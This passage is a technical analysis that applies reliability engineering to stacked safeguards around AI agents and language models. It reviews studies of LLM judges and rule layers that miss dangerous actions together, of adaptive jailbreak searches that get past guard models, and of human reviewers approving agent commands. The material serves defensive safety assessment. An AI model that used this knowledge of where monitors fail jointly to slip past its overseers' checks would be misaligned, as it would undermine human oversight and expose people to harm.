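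β is also hard to apply when the safeguards have different PFDs. If the filter's PFD is 0.01 and the operator's is 0.1, a β of 0.1 gives a shared failure probability of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on which PFD the analyst uses. The second figure would mean that the operator fails every time the filter does. Bao and colleagues therefore restrict their version of the method to identical components with identical failure probabilities. Because a filter, an operator and a mechanical trip are so different, it is better to name the causes they share and estimate each one. An operator who relies on the filter creates a further dependence, which no figure for equipment can represent.

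### The alpha-factor model

The beta factor also covers only failures of a single component or of every component in the group, but a fault may disable two sensors out of three. The *alpha-factor model* allows for this by specifying the fraction of failure events that involve one component, two components, and so on.

Suppose the records for groups of three identical sensors contain 100 failure events. One sensor failed in 95 events, two sensors failed in 3 events, and all three failed in 2 events. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The events include 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 sensor failures, or about 36 for each position in the group. If a sensor's PFD is 0.01, each event therefore represents a probability of about 0.01 / 36 = 0.00028.

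Now suppose the shutdown needs signals from at least two of the three sensors, so that a single false reading cannot stop the plant. It fails in three ways:

| Kind of failure | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three sensors fail through a shared cause | 2 × 0.00028 | 0.00056 |
| One of the three possible pairs fails through a shared cause | 3 × 0.00028 | 0.00084 |
| Two sensors fail separately | 3 × 0.0089² | 0.00024 |
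| Total | | 0.0016 |

Half of the total comes from pairs that fail through a shared cause, which the basic beta-factor model cannot represent. The Norwegian handbook *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) offers a compromise that keeps the beta factor but adjusts it for how the components vote.

The alpha-factor model requires a record of how many components failed in each event, but shared failures are so rare that few operators have a useful record of their own. A new learned safeguard may have none. When data are missing, analysts have to estimate the factors by judgement, whichever model they use.

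### How a checklist produces a beta factor

Checklists give that judgement some structure. The analyst scores how well the system is protected against shared failures, and a formula turns the scores into β. Bao and colleagues describe two such methods from the nuclear industry's literature.

In one method of estimating β, the analyst gives a number between 0 and 1 to each of 19 defences, such as design review or maintenance, and multiplies them together. One good score can make a poorly protected system look fairly well protected. If 18 defences are almost worthless and score 0.99 each, but the last scores 0.1, then β is 0.083.

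The other method, which R. A. Humphreys developed with the engineering firm Rolls-Royce and Associates, adds points instead. It grades a system from A (worst) to E (best) under each of eight headings, including redundancy and diversity, separation, safety culture and tests. Each grade is worth a fixed number of points, and β is the sum of the points divided by a constant. Experts chose the points so that β would stay within the range in the published literature, from about 0.001 for the best grades to 0.3 for the worst.

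These headings suit equipment that engineers can separate, inspect and maintain. A shared training set or base model would have to count as a lack of diversity. The original points do not reflect how often such sharing makes two models fail together.

### A digital reactor trip system

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear energy research centre, applied the points method to software in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*. They studied a digital system, based on the design of South Korea's APR-1400 reactor, that shuts down a reactor by releasing its control rods. The system has four divisions, each with two *bistable processors*, small computers that read the sensors and detect when the reactor must shut down. All eight processors run the same software.

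The analysis had five main steps:

1. Build a fault tree of the hardware, then add the ways in which software could give a wrong command or none.
2. Estimate the probability that the software of one processor fails.
3. Group the processors by what they share. All eight share their function, hardware, software and manufacturer, and the two in each division also share a location.
4. Score each group with the checklist to obtain its β, separately for hardware and software.
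5. Multiply each β by the processor's failure probability and enter the results in the fault tree.

The researchers assumed that software failures originate in human errors during development, estimated the probability of those errors, and scaled the result against existing systems. This gave the software failure probability in step 2, 0.000187, which did not come from tests. Step 3 allows a processor to belong to two groups, which an ordinary beta factor cannot handle without counting some failures twice.

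For the group of all eight processors, β was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. Having eight processors protects well against hardware failures, but they all run the same program and so share all its faults. Most of the difference in β comes from the first two headings in the checklist. Redundancy and diversity contributes 0.004 to the hardware figure and 0.24 to the software figure, while separation contributes almost nothing for hardware and 0.10 for software.

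The software figure depends heavily on judgement. A year earlier, Bao and colleagues had used the hardware checklist for the software too, which gave a β of 0.045 for both. They then changed the points to give more weight to human interaction and software diversity, and extended the range of β to 0.999, because they expected identical programs to fail together often. They called this a preliminary solution. The table shows how the same total failure probability was divided before and after the change.

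| Software failures of one bistable processor | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight processors fail | 0.0000085 | 0.0000803 |
| Both processors in a division fail | 0.0000232 | 0.0001062 |
| The processor fails alone | 0.0001554 | 0.0000006 |
| Total | 0.000187 | 0.000187 |

The new points multiplied by more than nine the probability that the software of all eight processors fails, although the reactor had not changed. Improving only the software's grade for redundancy and diversity by one step would lower β from 0.429 to 0.291.

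The 2022 split is more plausible for identical programs, but the method still gives some odd results. Another group of processors in the trip system combines the signals from the bistable processors. According to Bao and colleagues, the processors in this group all run the same software on the same inputs. Deterministic programs would then fail together, yet the study attributes 43% of this group's software failures to one processor failing alone.

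Despite the ninefold change, both studies give the same failure probability for the whole trip system, 0.00000127. About 95% of this comes from control rods that fail to drop for mechanical reasons. Bao and colleagues attribute the small effect of software to the system's high redundancy and reliable components. That redundancy must lie mainly outside the eight processors, because the probability that their software all fails together is 63 times the failure probability of the whole system. If the processors fail, a separate protection system or a manual trip can still shut down the reactor. The low total therefore depends on these two backups not sharing a cause of failure with the processors.

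Hauge and colleagues warn that uncritical calculations can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic reliability figures. They regard the results as a basis for comparing designs rather than as true values. It is sensible to treat a β from a checklist the same way, by trying several values and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The result changes little for the Idaho system, but it would change by a factor of nine for a plant that relied on the eight processors alone.

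### One intruder, two systems

An intruder can also be a shared cause. Chemical plants usually have a control system for normal operation and a separate safety system that shuts the plant down. Industry standards strongly recommend separate sensors, computers and valves for the two, so LOPA treats their physical failures as independent. But the two systems often exchange data over a network, and someone who breaks into one may be able to reach the other.

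Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, extend LOPA to include such attacks. They tried the method on a test installation at Qatar University, in which real industrial controllers run a simulated chemical reactor. The accident they considered was an overflow of the reactor vessel. Their analysis uses four probabilities:

| Attack | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Direct attack on the control system succeeds | 0.033 |
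| Direct attack on the safety system succeeds | 0.003 |
| Intruder in the control system reaches the safety system | 0.0426 |
| Intruder in the safety system reaches the control system | 0.2813 |

Attackers can compromise both the control system and the safety system in three ways. Separate direct attacks on both succeed with probability 0.033 × 0.003, or about 0.0001. An intruder enters only through the control system and then moves to the safety system with probability 0.033 × 0.997 × 0.0426, or 0.0014. The reverse route has probability 0.967 × 0.003 × 0.2813, or 0.0008. The total is about 0.0023. Multiplying the overall probabilities that each system is compromised would give 0.00015, about one-sixteenth of that total.

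Such attacks raise the reliability the safety system needs. The tolerable frequency of an overflow was once in a million years. Ordinary LOPA, which ignores attacks, requires a *risk reduction factor* (1 divided by the PFD) of 113, so the safety system may fail on one demand in 113. With the attack probabilities in the table, the required factor rises to 500.

This is because successful attacks already use up about 77% of the tolerable accident frequency, leaving 23% for physical failures of the safety system. If the probability of a successful direct attack on the safety system rose from 0.003 to about 0.0046, attacks would use up the whole allowance, and no improvement in the system's hardware could meet the target. Similarly, in the example plant, a better filter cannot compensate for the wrong pressure limit.

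The attack probabilities are much less certain than ordinary failure rates. Tantawy and colleagues based them on their own attempts to break into the installation and on a public database of vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether such probabilities are meaningful. The result is also sensitive to them. In a design with a direct-attack probability of 0.004 instead of 0.003, the required factor rose from 500 to 643, even though the safety system was harder to reach through the control system.

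In the example plant, the controller and the filter may well be on the same network. An intruder could then use the controller to send hazardous commands and also switch off the filter. Such an attack would increase both the number of hazardous commands and the filter's PFD, so a common-cause term for the safeguards alone would not fully account for it. The analyst would need a separate scenario that starts with the intrusion and counts only the safeguards that the intruder cannot reach.

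### The overflow at Buncefield

The petrol tank that overflowed at Buncefield in December 2005 had two devices to prevent an overflow. A gauge showed the operators the petrol level and controlled their alarms, and a separate switch was supposed to stop the flow if the level rose too high. That night the gauge stuck, so the display showed a constant level and no alarm sounded, much as in Scenario C, and the switch did not work either.

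According to the British regulators' 2011 report on the causes, the switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. Nobody had fitted the padlock, because the people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for. The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and nobody had found out why.

The contractor who came to repair the gauge had also installed the switch, and the same site managers were responsible for checking that both worked. Because the gauge and the switch were different devices, a fault tree that contained only equipment would probably have shown their failures as independent. A beta factor for identical components would not have covered this link either.

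The regulator's review criticised later LOPA studies for their incomplete lists of initiating events, and these gaps make shared causes easier to miss. If an analyst does not list a stuck gauge as an initiating event, nobody examines which alarms it silences or who maintains the device that should act next.

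## Measured joint failures of AI safeguards

Analysts who search for shared causes of failure find only the ones they think of. They can also run several safeguards on the same demands and count how often all of them fail, whatever the reason. Two studies from 2026 did this with safeguards around language models, one using a fixed set of dangerous actions and the other using an automated attacker that adapted to the safeguards.

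### A rule layer and four LLM judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards for *AI agents*, language models that act through software tools, for example by running commands on a server. One bad command can delete a company's database, so many developers install safeguards that check each action before it runs. Yang used 1,119 actions, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The 560 labelled "block" are the demands.

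One of the five safeguards was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The other four were LLM judges: Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each safeguard judged every action separately, so Yang could later work out which actions any combination would have let through. No attacker adapted the actions to the safeguards.

The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their failures had been independent, about 6 actions (1.1%) would have got past both judges, but 29 (5.2%) did. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

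The rule layer alone missed 13.4% of the actions. Both it and Opus missed 1.3% (7 actions), compared with the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. The rule layer missed about 12% of the actions that Opus missed, roughly the same as its failure rate on the rest. A plausible reason is that the rule layer matches text while a judge interprets it, so different actions are difficult for each.

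### Counting equivalent independent layers

To compare such combinations, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{all fail})}{\ln g}$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the safeguards' miss rates, which for two safeguards is $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. If $m$ safeguards fail independently, they all fail with probability $g^m$, and $n = m$.

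For Haiku and Opus, $g$ is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.0518, so $n$ = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 = 1.32. The two judges together protect as well as 1.32 independent judges would. For the rule layer and Opus, $g$ is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and $n$ = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.06. A value above 2 means the two failed together less often than independent safeguards would, but the difference here is only about one action, with 7 joint misses compared with the roughly 8 expected under independence.

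The count can be misleading when the safeguards' miss rates are very different. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of demands, and a second misses 50%, including every demand the first misses. The second safeguard adds nothing, yet $n$ = ln 0.01 / ln √(0.01 × 0.5) = 1.74. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each combination beside the measured one. To calculate an accident frequency, an analyst should use the joint miss rate rather than $n$, because two combinations with the same $n$ can miss very different shares of demands.

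### Scoring a request for human review

A safeguard in Yang's test could also answer "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions, far more often than the others. It missed 1.4% of the actions and was the most accurate judge if "review" counts as catching the action, but it missed 9.8% if "review" counts as not stopping it.

Yang lists five conclusions that depended on this choice, and the lenient scoring favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 of the actions that all three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those were requests for review. The lenient scoring also made its failures look less correlated with those of the Claude judges than the strict scoring did.

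The right scoring depends on what happens after the request. If the action runs without review, the strict figure applies. If a person reviews it, the request is a demand on another safeguard with its own PFD. If that reviewer wrongly approves one dangerous action in ten, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer together would let through 0.014 + 0.084 × 0.1, or about 2.2%, of the dangerous actions.

The following table uses the strict scoring, whereas the figures for Haiku, Opus and the rule layer in the previous two sections use the lenient scoring. The table's second column is the product of the individual miss rates.

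| Combination | Missed by all if independent | Actually missed by all | Equivalent layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.5% | 6.3% | 1.32 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2.09 |
| Three Claude judges | 0.28% | 5.7% | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 0.028% | 3.4% | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 0.0039% | 0.36% | 2.77 |

With strict scoring, any two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.86 to 2.09. Multiplying the miss rates of all four judges gives a joint miss rate about 120 times too low. The four judges together still missed only a third as many actions as the best one alone.

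The last row is based on just two actions that all five safeguards missed in 560 demands. The 95% upper bound on the joint failure probability is therefore about 1.1%, three times the observed rate.

### What another safeguard adds

A safeguard's miss rate alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. Under the strict scoring, the three Claude judges all missed the same 32 actions. The rule layer caught 28 of these and GPT-5.5 caught 13, although the rule layer had the higher miss rate overall (13.9% against 9.8%).

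Improving one safeguard can also leave the combined system no better. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which reduced its strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But for every combination of three judges, the extended rule layer caught exactly the same actions missed by the judges as the original did. An owner who tested the two versions of the rule layer on their own would have seen a 20% relative reduction in the miss rate, but no such reduction occurred in the combined system.

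The rule layer's advantage is limited, because it missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the test set about cloud accounts, software deployment and similar subjects, compared with about 6% in each of the other two sets. Yang had tuned the rules on one of those two sets and added rules after finding gaps with the other. The overall miss rate of 13.4% therefore depends on how many actions each set contributes. Even if two safeguards fail independently, one that misses half of all dangerous actions will miss about half of those the other fails to catch.

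Yang also built the rule layer and the three test sets, so a test on another team's material is useful. On 558 risky commands from a public benchmark, the rule layer missed 77% and the three Claude judges missed between 60% and 73%. The failures of the rule layer and a judge were about halfway between independent and completely dependent. Difficulty accounted for most of the excess joint failures, which suggests that the near-independence in the main test was partly due to how easy the actions were.

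### Why independence remained unproven

Yang found no significant correlation between the rule layer and any judge. This does not establish independence, because a small test can easily miss a real correlation. Yang therefore also ran an *equivalence test* to check whether the data rule out any dependence larger than a chosen limit.

The test used the *odds ratio*, which measures how much the odds of the rule layer failing change when the judge has failed. A value of 1 means no association. Yang set the limits at 0.5 and 2 before collecting the final answers from the Claude judges. None of the four pairs passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10. For three of the pairs, joint failures were so rare that even an observed odds ratio of 1 would not have passed.

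All four pairs met a second, easier criterion, a correlation below 0.3. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also met it, even though they were clearly dependent, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang therefore rejected the criterion and claims only to have detected no dependence.

Putting an interval around the joint miss rate is simpler for an accident calculation. Seven joint misses in 560 demands are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 2.6%. A cautious analyst would use 2.6% for the rule layer and Opus. That is nearly twice the product of their miss rates, but the difference is modest compared with the fivefold error from multiplying the miss rates of Haiku and Opus.

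The individual miss rates were less stable than the pattern of joint failures. Anthropic's service used an older version of Opus for 50 of the 112 batches of actions, although Yang had requested the new version. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the field recording which model had answered. In a repeat with older versions throughout, Sonnet missed 21 actions instead of 95 under the lenient scoring, but a pair of judges still counted as far fewer layers than the rule layer paired with one judge. An owner who uses a hosted model therefore needs to log its version with every decision.

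### Correlated errors across language models

Using judges from different companies to make their failures less similar helped little in Yang's test. Under the strict scoring, GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge was worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. Yang then tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets. Pairs that included it were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, so the small advantage of mixing companies largely disappeared.

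Earlier studies support this result. Yang reports that Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when models from different companies both err, they give the same wrong answer in most cases. Assessing two safeguards together requires a different figure, the probability that the second errs when the first does. The agreement rate measures only whether two models that both err give the same wrong answer, and two safeguards that both approve a dangerous action always do.

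Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If this also holds for safeguards, better judges would reduce joint failures by less than their individual miss rates suggest. For example, if two judges' miss rates each fell from 10% to 5%, but the probability that the second misses when the first does rose from 50% to 70%, the joint miss rate would fall from 5% to 3.5%, a 30% reduction. If their misses were independent, it would fall from 1% to 0.25%, a 75% reduction.

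Researchers have also measured joint failures in programs that language models write. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked twelve models to write programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. They then simulated majority votes among the programs. On average, 88% of single programs passed every test for their problem, compared with 91% of groups of five.

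Nogueira and colleagues divided the gain from voting by the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently. The ratio was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. If the failures had been independent, voting would have raised the pass rate to roughly 95%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the ratio was below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of instruction. The researchers also inspected the programs and found that some with different patterns of failure had the same underlying fault.

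*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the same kind of acceptance test and were run on a million random cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. This excess was smaller than for the students' programs, which failed together about ten times as often as expected, but the statistical evidence against independence was still overwhelming.

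| Failures per million cases | Students' programs | AI agents' programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average single program | 700 | 387 |
| Average majority vote of three | 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better individually, but groups of three were worse on average. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group, and 68% never failed. The rest failed on an average of about 416 cases, more than the average single program. The acceptance test was far too short to identify the groups that failed.

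These studies support Yang's finding that models from different companies share many errors. Their gains from voting do not apply to filters, because the studies involve writing software rather than detecting danger. A majority vote also needs two of three programs to work, while one working safeguard can stop an accident.

### Three questions about joint failure

When there is an attacker, the demands on the safeguards depend on the safeguards themselves. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied this with seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat. One safeguard was a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Four others checked the request or the protected model's internal state. The last two changed how the protected model answered, one by adding a safety instruction and the other by combining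 the model's answers to several altered copies of the request.

The researchers used automated searches for requests that would get past the safeguards and obtain help with 100 harmful tasks. They separate three questions that earlier work had often confused:

- Are the same tasks vulnerable behind different safeguards when the attacker adapts to each safeguard separately?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same input?
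- What does the assembled system let through when the attacker adapts to all of it?

Two safeguards can be vulnerable to the same harmful task without failing on the same request. For example, one request for the task may get past safeguard A but not B, and another may get past B but not A, so neither gets past both. An accident calculation uses the probability that one safeguard fails on an input given that the other has failed on that same input, so a correlation between vulnerable tasks cannot replace it.

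For the question about vulnerable tasks, pairs of safeguards around Vicuna had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the guard model, which blocked almost everything. When the researchers ran the same search twice with no safeguards, the results of the two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, with three estimates ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. The highest correlation between safeguards exceeded this average by only 0.026. No pair was distinguishable from two attacks on the unprotected model, so these correlations are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

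The safeguards' failures were correlated partly because some tasks are easier to get help with than others. Adjusting for task difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards around Vicuna, but only 34% around Llama-2. The safeguards were still far from independent, although the test could not attribute their correlation to similarities between them.

The baseline also needs several runs. For Llama-2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, higher than that of any pair of safeguards. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, which was no longer clearly higher than the correlations between safeguards.

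Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on shared inputs and found that four changed almost nothing. Two safeguards around Vicuna blocked none of the 800 attack requests, so the protected model answered as if both were absent. Their correlation of exactly 1 reflects this lack of effect and is not evidence that they had identical weaknesses.

A safeguard can block many requests while preventing little harm. One of the checks around Llama-2 blocked 514 of 800 requests, but almost all of those would have failed anyway because the model refused them. Counting every attack as a demand on the safeguard would credit it with stopping 64% of them, but for an accident estimate, only attacks that would otherwise succeed count as demands.

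### What the assembled system let through

Alotaibi and Ahmed first estimated how the full system would perform by counting the tasks on which every safeguard had failed when attacked separately. They then attacked the full system. The table shows the share of tasks for which the attacker obtained harmful help.

| Arrangement | Strongest safeguard alone | Estimate from separate attacks | Assembled system |
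| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Vicuna, without the guard model | 0.647 | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Llama-2, without the guard model | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.063 |

With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded to reveal a difference. Without it, both estimates were too optimistic, and for Llama-2 the assembled system let through almost five times as many attacks as estimated. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards around Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

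Multiplying the six separate success rates for Vicuna would have given a much worse estimate, about 0.14 instead of the measured 0.573. The main reason is that the protected model itself resisted about a quarter of the attacks. Each of the six rates already includes this resistance, so multiplying them counts it six times, much as multiplying the PFDs of the plant's filter and trip counts one pressure limit twice.

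Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the estimate and the assembled system to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the search may explain much of it. Against Vicuna with no safeguards, the search succeeded on 74% of tasks, but not the same ones each time. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. An estimate from separate attacks would therefore be about 7 percentage points too low even if the safeguards did nothing. The measured gap was similar for three of the four pairs, which had estimates of 65% to 67%, while attacks on the assembled pairs succeeded on 72% to 76%. Attacking the assembled system avoids this error, whatever its cause.

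### False alarms of combined safeguards

False alarms combine in the opposite way from misses. A dangerous request gets through only if every safeguard misses it, but one false alarm is enough to block a harmless request. If the safeguards have false alarm rates $q_j$ and raise false alarms independently, then

$$P(\text{harmless request blocked}) = 1 - \prod_j (1-q_j)$$

When false alarms are rare and independent, the combined false alarm rate is close to the sum of the safeguards' individual rates. Positive correlation lowers the combined rate, because safeguards that block the same harmless requests block fewer in total than safeguards that each block different ones. Using diverse safeguards therefore tends to reduce joint misses but increase the total number of false alarms.

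Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards on Vicuna with 100 harmless requests. In seven arrangements, each with a single safeguard, the model refused between 8% and 39% of the requests, including the 8% it refused with no safeguard. Overall, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one arrangement, compared with the 81% expected if refusals were independent. Because the refusals overlapped, combining the safeguards seemed to block fewer harmless requests than independence would predict.

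The assembled system refused 83% of the requests, including 23 that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers, and combining them with the others produced these new refusals. The assembled system also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests, of a kind that models tend to refuse too often. A safety figure for such a system has little practical value, since almost nobody could use the system.

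Misses and false alarms also have to come from the same test, because combining misses from one run with false alarms from another would give a pair of error rates that the judge did not show in either run. When Yang repeated the test with older versions, Sonnet missed 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless ones. The newer Sonnet missed 95 and raised 4 false alarms. Part of this difference may come from how Yang presented the actions, because an earlier run, recorded as using the same old version, had 38 misses and 6 false alarms.

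A second learned filter could make the example plant less safe. Suppose it misses half of the hazardous commands that the first filter misses, as Haiku and Opus each did with the other's misses. Scenario A then causes 0.000005 fewer accidents a year. If the second filter also blocks a needed cooling command 0.2 times a year, and never one that the first filter blocks, Scenario D causes 0.0002 more accidents a year, about forty times the number prevented in Scenario A.

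### How the attacker and the grader affect the result

The guard model was by far the strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test. The attacker obtained harmful help with 3% of tasks using the main search method, but with 19% using a second method that worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. The other six safeguards let through less under the second method, as expected from a smaller search.

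A real attacker can choose either method, so 3% is not an upper bound on what the guard model lets through. An estimate of harm from attacks should use the worst result among the methods tested, and even that may be too low if a better method exists.

The results also depend on how an attack's success is judged. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model as the judge, and it declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. Counting these as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards under the main method. A second model judged 167 of the 240 to be harmful. As with Yang's requests for review, the way missing decisions are counted could change how reliable a safeguard appears.

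One of the researchers also graded 618 answers, most of them difficult for the model to grade, without seeing the model's verdicts. The researcher judged 494 of them harmful, while the model judged 402 harmful. The published success rates may therefore be somewhat low, though the sample provides little evidence about easy cases and only one person graded it.

### Which result to use in an estimate

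Yang's joint miss rates are easier to use in an accident calculation. All the safeguards judged the same actions and returned only a verdict, so an analyst can replace the product of two probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) with the measured joint rate. The accident frequency is the same whether the joint failures came from difficult actions or from similar training. Yang could not settle the cause, because difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and scored requests for review.

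The joint rates apply only to demands like those in the test. A real agent might react to a blocked action by trying another way to do the same thing, so the safeguards would face several demands in a row. A test with a fixed list of actions cannot measure how often all the safeguards would fail before the agent gave up.

Alotaibi and Ahmed test the assembled system against an attacker who adapts, so their results capture interactions that would not show up in the safeguards' separate verdicts. But the success rates are specific to two small models from 2023 and the search methods used. Correlations are also hard to measure when a safeguard rarely fails. The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values reflect how rarely it failed and are weak evidence of independence.

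Yang notes that the correlations between judges resemble those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The resemblance confirms little because Yang measured failures on the same input, while the earlier version measured whether the same tasks were vulnerable to separate attacks.

Neither study is large enough to confirm a very low joint failure probability. Even if two safeguards never failed together in 560 demands, the 95% upper bound on their joint failure probability would be about 0.5%. That is more than fifty times the 0.01% expected for the example plant's filter and trip if they failed independently.

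## Human reviewers behind a learned filter

Every estimate for Scenario A so far has used a PFD of 0.1 for the operator, with or without the filter. But with the filter in place, the only hazardous commands that reach the operator are those the filter missed, and the operator may fail on far more than a tenth of them.

### What the credit of 0.1 assumes

The 0.1 covers the alarm equipment as well as the person. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, requires an owner who claims to reduce the risk by more than a factor of 10 to treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system under the standard IEC 61511.

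Even a factor of 10 depends on conditions that plants do not always meet. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether owners do enough to ensure that the operator has a 90% chance of success. The instrument has to work, the alarm must not be disabled or suppressed, and the operator has to know the right response. The Process Improvement Institute, in *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), adds that the operator needs enough time and the physical ability to act, and notes that operators almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds.

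The independence rule for alarms usually concerns shared hardware, such as the transmitters, communication networks and input and output cards listed in The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*. When a learned filter screens commands first, the rule must also cover the information that triggers the alarm. If the plant's alarm sounded only when the filter flagged a command, the operator would get no alarm for the commands the filter missed and would miss them too, however well trained. The example plant avoids this because its alarm responds to the measured pressure.

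### What a filter changes for the person behind it

A good filter reduces how often the operator sees real danger. Before the owner installed it, hazardous commands and losses of cooling water set off the alarm about 1.1 times a year. With the filter, they set it off 0.31 times a year: 0.01 from missed commands, 0.1 from lost cooling water and 0.2 from cooling commands that the filter wrongly blocks. If there are also 12 false alarms a year, the share of alarms that are real falls from 8% to 2.5%. Missed commands cause an alarm only once a century, so most operators will never see one.

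Psychologists have studied how rarity affects people who search for dangerous things, such as knives in luggage or tumours in X-ray images. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background, and they were bad at finding tools that seldom appeared. In a later game with 78 kinds of illegal items to find, players missed 73% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but only 8% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Some of that gap could come from rare items that were also harder to recognise.

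People who expect few targets stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. But some of their misses come from responding too quickly, and observers can catch these when they are allowed to correct their last answer. Researchers therefore dispute how much rarity alone explains high miss rates in practice. The experiments also apply better to a reviewer who looks through a stream of commands than to an operator who responds to an alarm.

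A reviewer who sees only the commands that the filter blocks has far fewer to check, but most of them are false alarms. At 365,000 commands a year, a filter that wrongly blocks one harmless command in a thousand produces about 365 false alarms for each hazardous command it catches. The reviewer also never sees the hazardous commands that the filter misses, and so cannot stop them. If the reviewer may release blocked commands, and wrongly releases one hazardous command in ten, the share of hazardous commands that gets through rises about elevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109.

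Reliance on the filter's verdict is harder to quantify. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a guide to a nuclear industry method for estimating human error, draws on research into how people make sense of events. People fit new information into their existing view of the situation and may explain away whatever does not fit. An operator who knows that the filter has approved every recent command may blame a strange pressure reading on a faulty sensor.

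### People who approve the actions of AI agents

The largest recent test of human approval comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares user approval with a learned classifier that checks the commands. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

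The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' PFD was 0.86, far above the usual 0.1. It was 0.95 (110 of 116) on the commands that the classifier missed. Putting such a reviewer behind the classifier would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

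The testers did not work behind the classifier, so reliance on it cannot explain the rise in their miss rate from 0.86 to 0.95. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so chance may also explain part of the difference. A company ran the study on a product it was about to make the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A plant operator with a clear alarm and a practised response should have a miss rate well below 0.86.

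The effect of repetition is probably more general. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Outside the study, users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence by itself because most commands are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval.

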